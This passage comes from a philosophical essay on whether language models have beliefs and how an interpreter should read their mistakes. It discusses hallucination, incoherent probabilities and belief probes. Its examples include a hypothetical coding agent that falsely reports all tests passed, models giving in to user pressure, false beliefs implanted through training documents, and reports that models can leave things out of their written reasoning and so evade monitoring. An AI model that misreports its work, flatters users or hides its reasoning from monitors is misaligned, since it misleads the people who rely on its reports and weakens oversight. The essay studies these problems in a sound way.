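Davidson's claim that a subject must be mostly right about its surroundings also becomes weaker. It relied on the shared cause of two creatures' reactions, and when a person and a text-only model both react to a story about a rabbit, the nearest shared cause is the story rather than a rabbit. An interpreter can still expect the model to have many true beliefs about rabbits, but she expects this because she has learned from experience that people have written about rabbits accurately.

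Knowledge maximisation doesn't require the subject to be like us, so a different learning history weakens the case for it less. The interpreter has to find out what training put the model in a position to know. If people can gain knowledge from books, it isn't clear why a model couldn't, but an answer it gave because training rewarded guessing wouldn't count as knowledge. Lewis's version remains useful within a conversation, as the example of the moved file shows, but it is little help in identifying the beliefs that pretraining produced.

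Dennett never required a believer to have a particular history. But his interpreter starts from desires that nearly everyone has, such as the desire for food. A language model has no need for food, so the interpreter has to base her first guesses about its desires on its training.

The argument from success applies as well to language models as to shepherds, but it supports attributing true beliefs about different things. While the shepherd had to be right about the ground, a model had to be right about what people would write, what they would approve of and what the tests would check. Where these depend on how the world is, an interpreter can expect the model to be right about the world too.

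## How to read a machine's mistakes

An interpreter who expects a language model to be right about most things still has to interpret its mistakes. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program and run its 40 tests. The agent edits the program, runs the tests and writes, "All the tests passed." In fact, two failed. The interpreter could read this false statement in at least five ways.

| Reading | What the agent is doing | Further behaviour that would favour this reading |
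|---|---|---|
| False belief | It thinks all 40 tests passed, perhaps because it misread the results | It builds on the repair as if it worked, and revises that later work once someone shows it the results |
| Different meaning | By "all the tests" it means the 38 that concern the files it changed | It uses the phrase this way in other reports |
| Role | It is writing what a character would say, because it takes the task for a piece of fiction | It drops the claim when the programmer says the story is over |
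| Lie | It believes two tests failed and wants the programmer to think otherwise | It avoids the faulty functions in its own work, and admits the failures when the programmer will see the results anyway |
| No belief | It is writing a sentence that often ends such reports | Its answer changes with trivial changes of wording, and nothing else it does depends on the answer |

An interpreter who only maximises truth will prefer the second reading, because it makes the statement true. As with the friend who called a ketch a yawl, she needs to hear the phrase used again before she can tell whether the machine means something different by it or she is just excusing a mistake. The last reading also covers guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that scoring rewards guessing, which is a reason to expect many guesses.

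### Walking to France

Many critics of language models think the last reading is always the right one. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue against these critics. Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, plans and knowledge, and they consider three kinds of failure that seem to show otherwise.

*Hallucination* is the usual word for a model's confident inventions. Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It replied that Dave Yeates had walked along the seabed to Calais at low tide in 1975, in about 5 hours and 2 minutes. They then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, and it said no, because the water is too wide and too deep. They had adapted their question from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called such answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that there were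 no concepts behind them.

Models also make mistakes in planning. Researchers gave them hundreds of Blocksworld puzzles, in which the solver has to find a sequence of moves that will rearrange coloured blocks. GPT-3 produced a workable plan 1 per cent of the time, and people 78 per cent. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks that models loosely recall plans from their training text and don't plan at all.

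The third kind of mistake is fragile reasoning. In an old puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. ChatGPT solved it, but gave the same long solution when the boat was big enough for everything. Models also showed the *reversal curse*. GPT-4 correctly answered 79 per cent of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33 per cent of reversed questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

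Cappelen and Dever reply that people make the same kinds of mistakes. An eight-year-old contradicts himself, makes things up, and may answer a question about the capital of Missouri by saying that he flew in a helicopter yesterday. Nobody concludes that he has no beliefs. They think we can learn what a mind is like from its poor performance, but that it is a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that there is no mind.

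This seems right about the child, but we also have evidence of his beliefs from what he does. He looks for his shoes where he left them and runs from wasps. ChatGPT 3.5 could only write, so an interpreter who discounted its bad answers had little to go on besides its good ones. The comparison works better for an agent that also edits files and runs programs.

### The same failings in 2026

A critic could answer that models fail more often than even a child. Cappelen and Dever point out that the comparison depends on which tasks we choose, and that a newer model might soon do better.

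Newer models have done much better at planning. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 deliberately complex Blocksworld problems, while two conventional planning programs, each limited to 300 seconds per problem, solved 22 and 13. Kambhampati's explanation also now looks weaker. If models only recalled text about blocks and lorries, they should fail when experimenters replace the names of things with meaningless symbols. GPT-4.1 did fail every such problem in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of them, nearly as many as one of the best planning programs. But progress has been uneven. On four sets of planning problems in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97 per cent without help, while GPT-5.4 did much worse unless it worked within a system that first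 translated the problems into a formal planning language.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that 44 per cent of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34 per cent had weakened. In 2023, ChatGPT invented 55 per cent of the works it cited in short literature reviews. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. The reversal curse and hallucinations about specialised subjects had weakened but not gone away.

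Models still make mistakes that are hard to explain by the difficulty of the task. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind test of how consistently models answer easy questions correctly, in which the best score was 92.4 per cent. By late 2026, then, a critic can no longer say that the best models plan worse than children, but can still say that they make odd mistakes.

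### Errors in the wrong places

Some answers are so wrong that we doubt the speaker understood the question. Someone who says that the capital of Missouri is St Louis has made an ordinary mistake. If he instead answers "Only on Tuesdays", he seems not to have understood what we asked. His answer makes sense, though, if he explains that he thought we had asked about his yoga class.

Cappelen and Dever look for similar explanations of what models do. When they told ChatGPT to read the farmer puzzle carefully and not assume it was familiar, its solution put everything in the boat at once. Before that, it had behaved like a student who answers the question he expects. The question about the Channel assumes that someone has walked across it, so no direct answer could be correct, and a system with a strong compulsion to answer would have to invent one.

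If the explanation for the Channel answer is right, models should go wrong more often when a question contains a false assumption. *SPINE* (2026) offers some support. In its experiments, every model was more likely to start without the right answer when the user's question contained a false assumption than when the user asked for something unethical. Models were also worse at resisting pressure from users in the false-assumption cases.

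An error can also be disturbing because the task was easy. Someone who adds 3,477 and 2,508 and gets 5,975 can probably add, but we would wonder about someone who thought that 1 and 1 make 3. Cappelen and Dever reply that what counts as easy depends on the conditions a mind is suited to. People who look at the inside of a hollow mask see a face that bulges towards them, because human vision developed among faces that do bulge. We don't conclude from this that they can't see. Likewise, because of how a model was trained, some conditions that are normal for us may not be normal for it, and vice versa.

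Explaining a machine's mistake as "abnormal for a model" is plausible, but it could excuse any mistake. An interpreter who explains every failure this way has stopped testing her interpretation. She should be able to predict where the next failures will occur, as psychologists can with the hollow mask illusion. Cappelen and Dever accept that some failures should count against an interpretation. They compare deciding which ones count to judging a safecracker who fails to open a safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, his gang can still plan around what he can do, but if his failures follow no pattern, crediting him with any skill is of little use.

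Cappelen and Dever also argue that Kambhampati's explanation, even if correct, would not rule out planning. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping his hoof, but he was watching his trainer and stopped when the man's posture changed. Cappelen and Dever imagine a mathematician who writes proofs one chalk mark at a time by watching his colleagues' faces. If he can prove new theorems and use them to prove others, he is doing mathematics by an unusual method. Loosely recalling plans might similarly be a way of planning, if it is flexible enough to handle new problems. The test with meaningless symbols suggests that some models now have this flexibility, however they achieve it.

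### Borrowing from anthropology

Anthropologists have faced a similar problem with people. The Azande of central Africa believed that a man inherits witchcraft from his father, and that an autopsy could prove he was a witch. The men of a clan are all related through the male line, so one proven witch should mean that they are all witches. When the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard pointed this out, the Azande saw the sense of the argument but didn't change their beliefs. He thought their indifference was irrational.

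*Zande Sorites* (2014) compares his argument to the ancient puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so repeating this step can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. Almost everyone rejects this conclusion but still talks about heaps. On this interpretation, the Azande were no more irrational than the rest of us. Other scholars have read magical beliefs as symbols, as early attempts at science, or as reasonable by the standards of the society that holds them.

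Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, propose using the methods of these debates to understand language models. They recommend pragmatic approaches that allow more than one kind of explanation, and they think these can also show when behaviour really is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms. An interpreter could then explain why a model repaired a program by citing the model's beliefs and goals, but explain a bizarre answer by how the software splits words into pieces. Davidson would object if she relied on the second kind of explanation too often, since he thought we can recognise irrationality only against a background of reasonable thought.

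An interpreter may need to distinguish between kinds of belief. The anthropologist Dan Sperber separates *intuitive* beliefs, which people experience as plain fact, from *reflective* beliefs, which they hold for reasons they have in mind, such as the authority of whoever told them. Cognition and Culture's *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* sets out the distinction. A person can hold a reflective belief while only half understanding it, and so fail to draw conclusions that seem obvious to others. Something similar might be true of a model that can state a rule from a manual but doesn't apply it.

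### A bet that always loses

The Azande were inconsistent about one subject, but Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are bound to be incoherent because of how they produce text. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software then picks either the most probable word or a random one, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose horses A and B are in the same race, so they can't both win. Someone asks a model, in separate conversations, how likely A is to win, how likely B is to win, and how likely it is that one of them will win. The model's three probabilities reflect three opinions about the odds.

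| Opinion | Probability the model gives it | A wins | B wins | A or B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the software always picks the most probable answer, the model will output 30 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, but only 30 per cent for "A or B", because the second and third opinions both give that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6. A sensible person with the same doubts would average the three opinions and get 21 per cent for A (0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20), 25 per cent for B and 46 per cent for either, which is consistent.

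A bookmaker could exploit the model's answers. Suppose each ticket pays $100 if it wins. The model buys a ticket on A for $30 and a ticket on B for $40, and sells the bookmaker a ticket on "A or B" for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If either horse wins, the model collects $100 and pays the bookmaker $100. If neither wins, nobody pays anything. The model loses $40 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

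Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 to each of the rankings BCA, CAB and CBA. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. A trader could repeatedly take it through this cycle of exchanges, charging a small fee for each one.

Goldstein assumes the model is uncertain about odds and preferences, and that the probabilities it gives to related sentences fit together. He thinks training encourages both. But a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers could calculate the average, and would then be nearly certain the next figure should be 21. Writing out its reasoning would make the incoherence less common but wouldn't rule it out, because the model might still reason differently in another conversation.

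Incoherence of this kind would rule out belief only if believers had to satisfy all the rules of decision theory, and Goldstein accepts that this requirement is too strict, since people probably don't satisfy them either. He sees a deeper difference in how we explain the behavior. We explain people's lapses as random noise or particular biases that interfere with a general tendency to pursue what they want. With a language model, he says, we can better explain everything it writes by saying that it follows its word probabilities.

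Dennett's reply about the Martians and the stockbroker applies here too, since explaining a model's output by word probabilities doesn't rule out explaining it by beliefs and desires. As with the contradictions about Balzac, whether incoherence counts against attributing beliefs depends a good deal on how widespread it is. Goldstein suggests measuring how often models are incoherent and comparing the rate with people's.

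Goldstein also points out that the argument is much weaker within a single conversation. If the model can see that it has already said 30 per cent and 40 per cent, it can answer 70 per cent. This gives some support to the idea that each conversation involves a separate agent. But he wonders whether such an agent would have coherent beliefs or would only be sticking to whatever it happened to say first.

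### Lying, acting and changing one's mind

To call a false statement a lie, the interpreter has to know that the model believes something else. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explain why this is hard to establish in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on *strategic* deception, in which an agent acts in order to give someone a false belief, as a poker player does when bluffing. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens doors. To find out whether it is trying to deceive its owner, we would have to see how it responds when the owner is plainly suspicious.

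Role-play is often hard to rule out. In one widely used test, a model plays a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, although its instructions implied otherwise. But it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers told Gemini after scenes like this one that it could stop role-playing, and asked it about itself, it nearly always went back to saying that it was Gemini.

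Researchers got a different result by telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. It might only have been following instructions, but telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The researchers think the first instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

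A model that says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another is not necessarily lying. The change of setting may have changed its belief, or it may have taken the new setting as fiction. Asking the same question in several ways is a good test of an honest speaker's beliefs, but a competent liar will also answer consistently.

Mistakes a model makes under pressure from a user are also hard to interpret. The model may have been persuaded, or it may be saying what the user wants to hear. *SPINE* counts a model as giving in only if it began with the right answer, which excludes simple ignorance. All the models gave in more often as the conversation went on. Those that resisted better were also more likely to return to the right answer after wavering, which suggests that they hadn't been fully persuaded.

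With people, the best evidence of a lie is an action that contradicts what they say. A model that only converses can contradict itself, but it may be unclear which statement gives its real belief. The coding agent also acts, which gives the programmer more evidence. She could repeat the task many times, changing only whether the agent expects her to see the test results. If it reports the two failures only when it expects her to see the results, it is probably not mistaken about the tests. It might still have learned a reflex in training, like the dog, so she should also try kinds of checks it is unlikely to have encountered before.

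### What misreading costs

Too much charity hides faults. If the programmer decides that "all the tests" must have meant the relevant ones, she will miss the two failures and her customers will find them. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mata v. Avianca, in which a lawyer filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the court sanctioned him, a colleague and their firm. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases with invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. The best models now rarely invent citations, but people who have come to trust them may check less often. Asking a model whether it is reliable doesn't help much, since nearly all models rate themselves as knowledgeable.

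With too little charity, an interpreter overlooks competence. Anyone who concluded from GPT-3's attempts at Blocksworld that language models can't plan would have been badly wrong about models released a few years later. An interpreter who treats every falsehood as meaningless text will also miss lies, because lying requires a belief about the truth and some idea of what the listener will think.

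A lawyer can protect himself by looking up every citation, whichever reading is correct. The model's developers need to know which reading is correct, because the remedies differ. They can correct a false belief by giving the model better information, and discourage guessing by changing how they score answers. If the model is lying, better information won't help, because it already knows the truth.

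## Whether evidence from inside a machine can replace charity

The programmer whose agent wrongly reported that all the tests had passed could also look inside the agent. Researchers can record every number a language model computes while processing a sentence, change any of them, and run the model again from the same starting point. Nobody can do this with a shepherd's brain. If an interpreter could find the machine's beliefs in these numbers, she might not have to assume in advance that most of those beliefs were true.

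*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) recommends looking inside language models because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on them. The landlady could learn what her lodger believed by offering him bets, but a language model can't receive money, and it's unclear whether it would care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for anyone to identify stable beliefs from their behaviour alone. Today's agents do much more, but many combinations of belief and desire can still explain what they do.

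### The Othello network

A *probe* is a small program, separate from the model, that learns to detect some feature from the model's internal activity. Suppose this activity consisted of only two numbers. They are 3 and 1 after the model reads "China is bigger than the Vatican", 4 and 2 after another true sentence, and 1 and 3 after the false sentence "Russia is smaller than Hungary". A probe that subtracts the second number from the first, and outputs "true" if the result is positive, gets all three right. A *linear* probe does the same with the thousands of numbers in a real model, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. An algorithm finds the weights from labelled examples, and the experimenter then tests the probe on new sentences. The probe never receives the sentences themselves, so if it does well, the model's activity must contain the information.

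A well-known early example, published in 2023, used the board game Othello, in which players take turns to place black or white discs. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves. According to *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026), the usual explanation is that the network keeps its own representation of the board. Using probes, researchers could tell from the network's activity which discs were where.

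A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses this information. A tree's rings contain information about past rainfall, but the tree does nothing with it. Researchers test whether the network uses the information with an *intervention*, in which they change the internal activity and see whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues changed the network's activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour. The network then mostly predicted moves that would have been legal on the altered board.

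This is good evidence that the network represents the board, and it doesn't require the network to be right about where the discs are. But to say what the altered activity represents, the researchers had to know what the network was using it for. They knew this because they had trained the network to predict moves. If they hadn't known its goal, they would have faced the belief-desire circle again.

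The researchers also had to choose the right categories. Linear probes did badly when used to identify black and white discs. Another group later found that such probes did well when used to identify the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that researchers may look for their own concepts and miss the ones the network uses.

### Where the labels come from

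To train a probe for belief, an interpreter would ideally use a list of sentences the model believes and a list of sentences it doesn't. She has no such lists, because the probe is meant to find out what the model believes. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used true and false sentences instead. This works only if the model believes most of the true sentences and few of the false ones, so training the probe already relies on charity.

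The sentences have to be about plain, settled facts, much as Davidson's interpreter starts with sentences about rabbits and rain. Herrmann and Levinstein would leave out sentences about free will, Keynesian economics or whether most people benefit from multivitamins. The interpreter needs to know whether each sentence is true and have good reason to think the model knows it too.

In a list of plain facts, the true sentences tend to share many other properties. "Paris is the capital of France" is also widely believed and easy to check online, and a probe that detected either of these properties could do as well as one that detected truth. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed for an even simpler reason. Their sentences contained no negations, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over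 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, where guessing would have given about 50.

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid using sentences labelled true or false by looking for something inside the model that behaved consistently. For example, the probabilities it gave to a sentence and its negation should add up to about 1. An interpreter can test this without knowing which of the two is true, just as she can know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even without knowing which. But she still assumes that the model's beliefs are coherent, which is the other half of Davidson's principle of charity.

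Consistency is also too weak a test. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe could pass it by tracking whether sentences are widely believed instead of whether they are true. Passing the test doesn't show which sentences the model takes to be true, either. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" 0.9 and its negation 0.1, it would pass just as well with the two numbers swapped, because they would still add up to 1.

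Sentences containing "and" seem to solve this last problem, but only if we assume that the model uses "and" as we do. Suppose a probe labels "Paris is in France" true, "Proust was Danish" false, and the two joined by "and" false. If we swap every label, the joined sentence becomes true although one of its parts is false, which breaks the rule for "and". But the swapped labels are consistent if the model uses "and" to mean "or", a reading we would naturally reject because of what we already assume about how it uses the word.

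### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What the representation must do | Relation to charity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match the truth on most questions where the model should know the answer | Close to Davidson's principle of correspondence |
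| Coherence | Stay consistent when sentences are reworded, negated or combined | Close to Davidson's principle of coherence |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers | None, but it makes the representation easier to read |
| Use | Affect what the model writes, as a belief would | None directly, but the tests assume that true beliefs help the model |

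They make the connection with charity themselves. They require accuracy because true beliefs should help to explain why models do so well, a version of the argument from success. They consider requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, as Lewis might have, but decide that this would be much harder to test. They allow that reasonableness might be a better standard for models trained on specially made data, since a developer could use such data to give a model reasonable but false beliefs.

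Uniformity seems less important to whether a model has beliefs. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern of activity that distinguishes true from false sentences can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Later researchers found two such patterns, one that works generally and one that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but an interpreter would have trouble reading them.

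Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate what it means for a model to use a belief with an imaginary model that must advise someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then alters the model's activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it recommends the newspaper. This suggests that the model was using its belief about umbrellas, but the experimenter is assuming that it wants to keep the person dry. If it wanted the person to get wet, it might recommend the apple at first and the umbrella after the change. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model whether it wants to inform people or deceive them, so the interpreter can't predict what it will write from its beliefs alone.

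Accuracy and coherence are therefore a form of charity, but an interpreter with a good probe may need to apply them only to a limited set of plain facts. If the probe also works on new subjects, she can use it to find out what the model believes when she doesn't know the answer or suspects the model is wrong. She might even discover a mistaken belief that the model never states.

### A log of thoughts

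Chalmers's proposed log of a system's thoughts would have to include much more than which sentences it takes to be true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active inside a system wouldn't show whether it was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even finding a whole proposition, such as that banks often refuse loans to members of a certain group, wouldn't show whether the system believed it or had it as a goal. The log would also have to include beliefs that aren't active at the moment. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, and a language model would store such a belief in its parameters.

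Chalmers considers this a long-term project but thinks partial progress should be possible. The log can include the states of a system that has no mind, just as such a system can have quasi-beliefs.

He also points out that Lewis's attempt to interpret Karl was the same kind of project. Lewis's interpreter knew every physical fact about Karl but still needed charity and rationalization. Someone with a complete record of a model's activity would likewise need some principle for deciding which parts of that activity were beliefs, and what they were about.

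Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this may provide a partial log. It can show which facts a model relied on or how it understood a question, but the interpreter still has to decide what the sentences mean and whether the model believes them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave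 no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. A belief's appearance in a model's written reasoning is still some evidence that the model holds it, but its absence is becoming weaker evidence that the model doesn't.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede doubt that anyone could identify a machine's beliefs and desires mainly from internal evidence. Their main example is the difference between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. Suppose an accountant's manager tells her to assume that prices will rise by 5 per cent. She uses this figure throughout the budget and keeps her other figures consistent with it, but she expects a rise of only 3 per cent and would use that for her own savings.

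If a model accepted something in this way, the acceptance could affect what it wrote, fit with its other states and appear across many topics. Friedman and Duede therefore think current probes can't tell acceptance from belief. Philosophers usually distinguish the two by what changes them. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, whereas an acceptance depends on what is at stake. To find out which the model has, an interpreter would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see how the model responds.

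Intentions raise a similar problem. Researchers found that a model writing a rhyming couplet represented a possible final word, such as "hat", before reaching the end of the line. But another possible word, "cat", also continued to affect what it wrote. The philosopher Iwan Williams (not the Williams of the earlier sections) thinks this counts against calling the state an intention, because someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose plans that leave them a good alternative in case the first plan fails. We can't tell from the internal finding alone whether the model was undecided or had chosen one word and kept the other as a fallback.

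They compare this with research on electric fish, which sense objects in the dark by producing an electric field. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only by watching the fish hunt that these signals came mostly from other fish, and that prey affected a much smaller area. When they applied signals to a smaller area, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

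Friedman and Duede argue that research should start with behaviour in varied conditions, though they don't claim that probes are worthless. They describe an experiment in which models said whether single-use plastics should be banned and then chose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about the subject, both their stated opinions and their choices changed. Such changes are useful to know about before deploying a model, and we can observe them without deciding whether the models have beliefs. But if we want to know what the models believe, behaviour alone still leaves us to choose among several interpretations, and probes were meant to narrow that choice.

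### Cakes at 450 degrees

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of evidence. They tried to give a model false beliefs, so they knew which mistakes to look for. Their 24 false claims ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square). One was that cakes should be baked at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot.

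They tried three ways of implanting each claim in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They stated the claim in the model's instructions, edited the model's internal settings directly, or trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true. Then they tested how deeply the model believed it:

- They checked whether the model applied the claim to related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
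- They challenged the claim. For example, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and should say what it actually believed, or had another model argue with it for four turns.
- They used probes to check whether the model represented the claim in the same way as things it took to be true.

Direct editing did badly on the first two tests. Instructions and invented documents both led the model to apply most of the claims to related tasks. When challenged, the model often retracted claims given only in its instructions, but it usually defended those it had learned from the documents, except some of the most absurd ones.

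The researchers trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge. Whether the claim was implanted through instructions or documents, the probe usually labelled it true and the correct claim false, again except for the most absurd claims. It therefore didn't distinguish claims that the model would give up from claims that it would defend. Challenging the model revealed this difference but didn't fully explain it. The model may have only accepted what its instructions said, as the accountant accepted her manager's figure, or it may have believed them and sensibly changed its mind when challenged.

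Training on documents didn't always produce a consistent belief either. After training on documents about the false law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Friedman and Duede mention the view that a person's beliefs can be fragmented, with different situations bringing out different beliefs. If the same is true of models, there may be no single answer to what this one believed about gravity.

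Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter kind of probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 that they hadn't implanted. They repeatedly trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts to find any linear difference between true and false statements, then tested it on the remaining one. When they had implanted the facts using documents, the probe detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. These included all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

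A model may believe a false claim even when a probe can pick it out. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of this. Similarly, a person can remember that a fact seemed strange when she first read it, and believe it anyway.

The cake example shows how charity about some subjects can help an interpreter find mistakes about others. She assumes that the model is mostly right about general knowledge, uses this assumption to train a probe, and then finds that the model represents the wrong baking temperature as true. Lewis's version of charity could also have led her to expect this mistake, because a sensible reader of 40,000 documents might well have believed them.

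### Honest answers and approved answers

Developers could try to train a machine to report its beliefs, instead of reading them from its activity. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider how to do this for *latent* facts, which the developers can't observe. In one of their examples, an engineer trains a machine to judge whether computer code is correct. Suppose all the engineer's judgements during training are right. The machine might learn to say what it thinks of the code, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Either would earn a perfect score in training. The two would give different answers only when the machine is later given code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

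Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback based only on a machine's behaviour can't guarantee an honest machine, even if the feedback is always correct during training. As with the models that aimed to please a grader, two different goals can do equally well throughout training, so the training may produce either. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training that the machine can learn to predict. A fully capable machine will then give the answers the engineer would approve, because those score highest.

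The result for perfect feedback assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes in at least some situations outside training, and that the training method has no preference among equally capable machines. Real training might favour honesty for some other reason, so the proof shows that dishonesty is possible but not how likely it is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the machine and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which excludes the alien contents that Cappelen and Dever imagined. Finally, they assume that the machine is never wrong about what it directly observes, which is a strict form of charity about its simplest beliefs.

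Friedl and colleagues also prove a result that supports charity. If a machine has enough information and understands its surroundings well enough, its honest answers will be true, so an interpreter could find out what it believes by finding out what is true. They illustrate the two kinds of mistake that such a machine avoids with a football referee who relies on his linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. He might give an honest but wrong answer because a linesman has made a mistake, or because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes and ignores them. But the result is derived from Richens and Everitt's theorem, so it holds only for machines that do nearly as well as possible however their surroundings change.

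The impossibility result doesn't apply to feedback based on a machine's internal activity, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such feedback in future work. But people also write the labels for training probes, so a probe might detect what people would call true instead of what the model believes. Researchers could test the probe on popular mistakes, such as "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." If it labels this sentence false, it probably isn't just detecting what most people believe. It could still be detecting what experts say. Testing for that would be hard, because the interpreter would need a sentence on which the experts are wrong and the machine can safely be assumed to be right.
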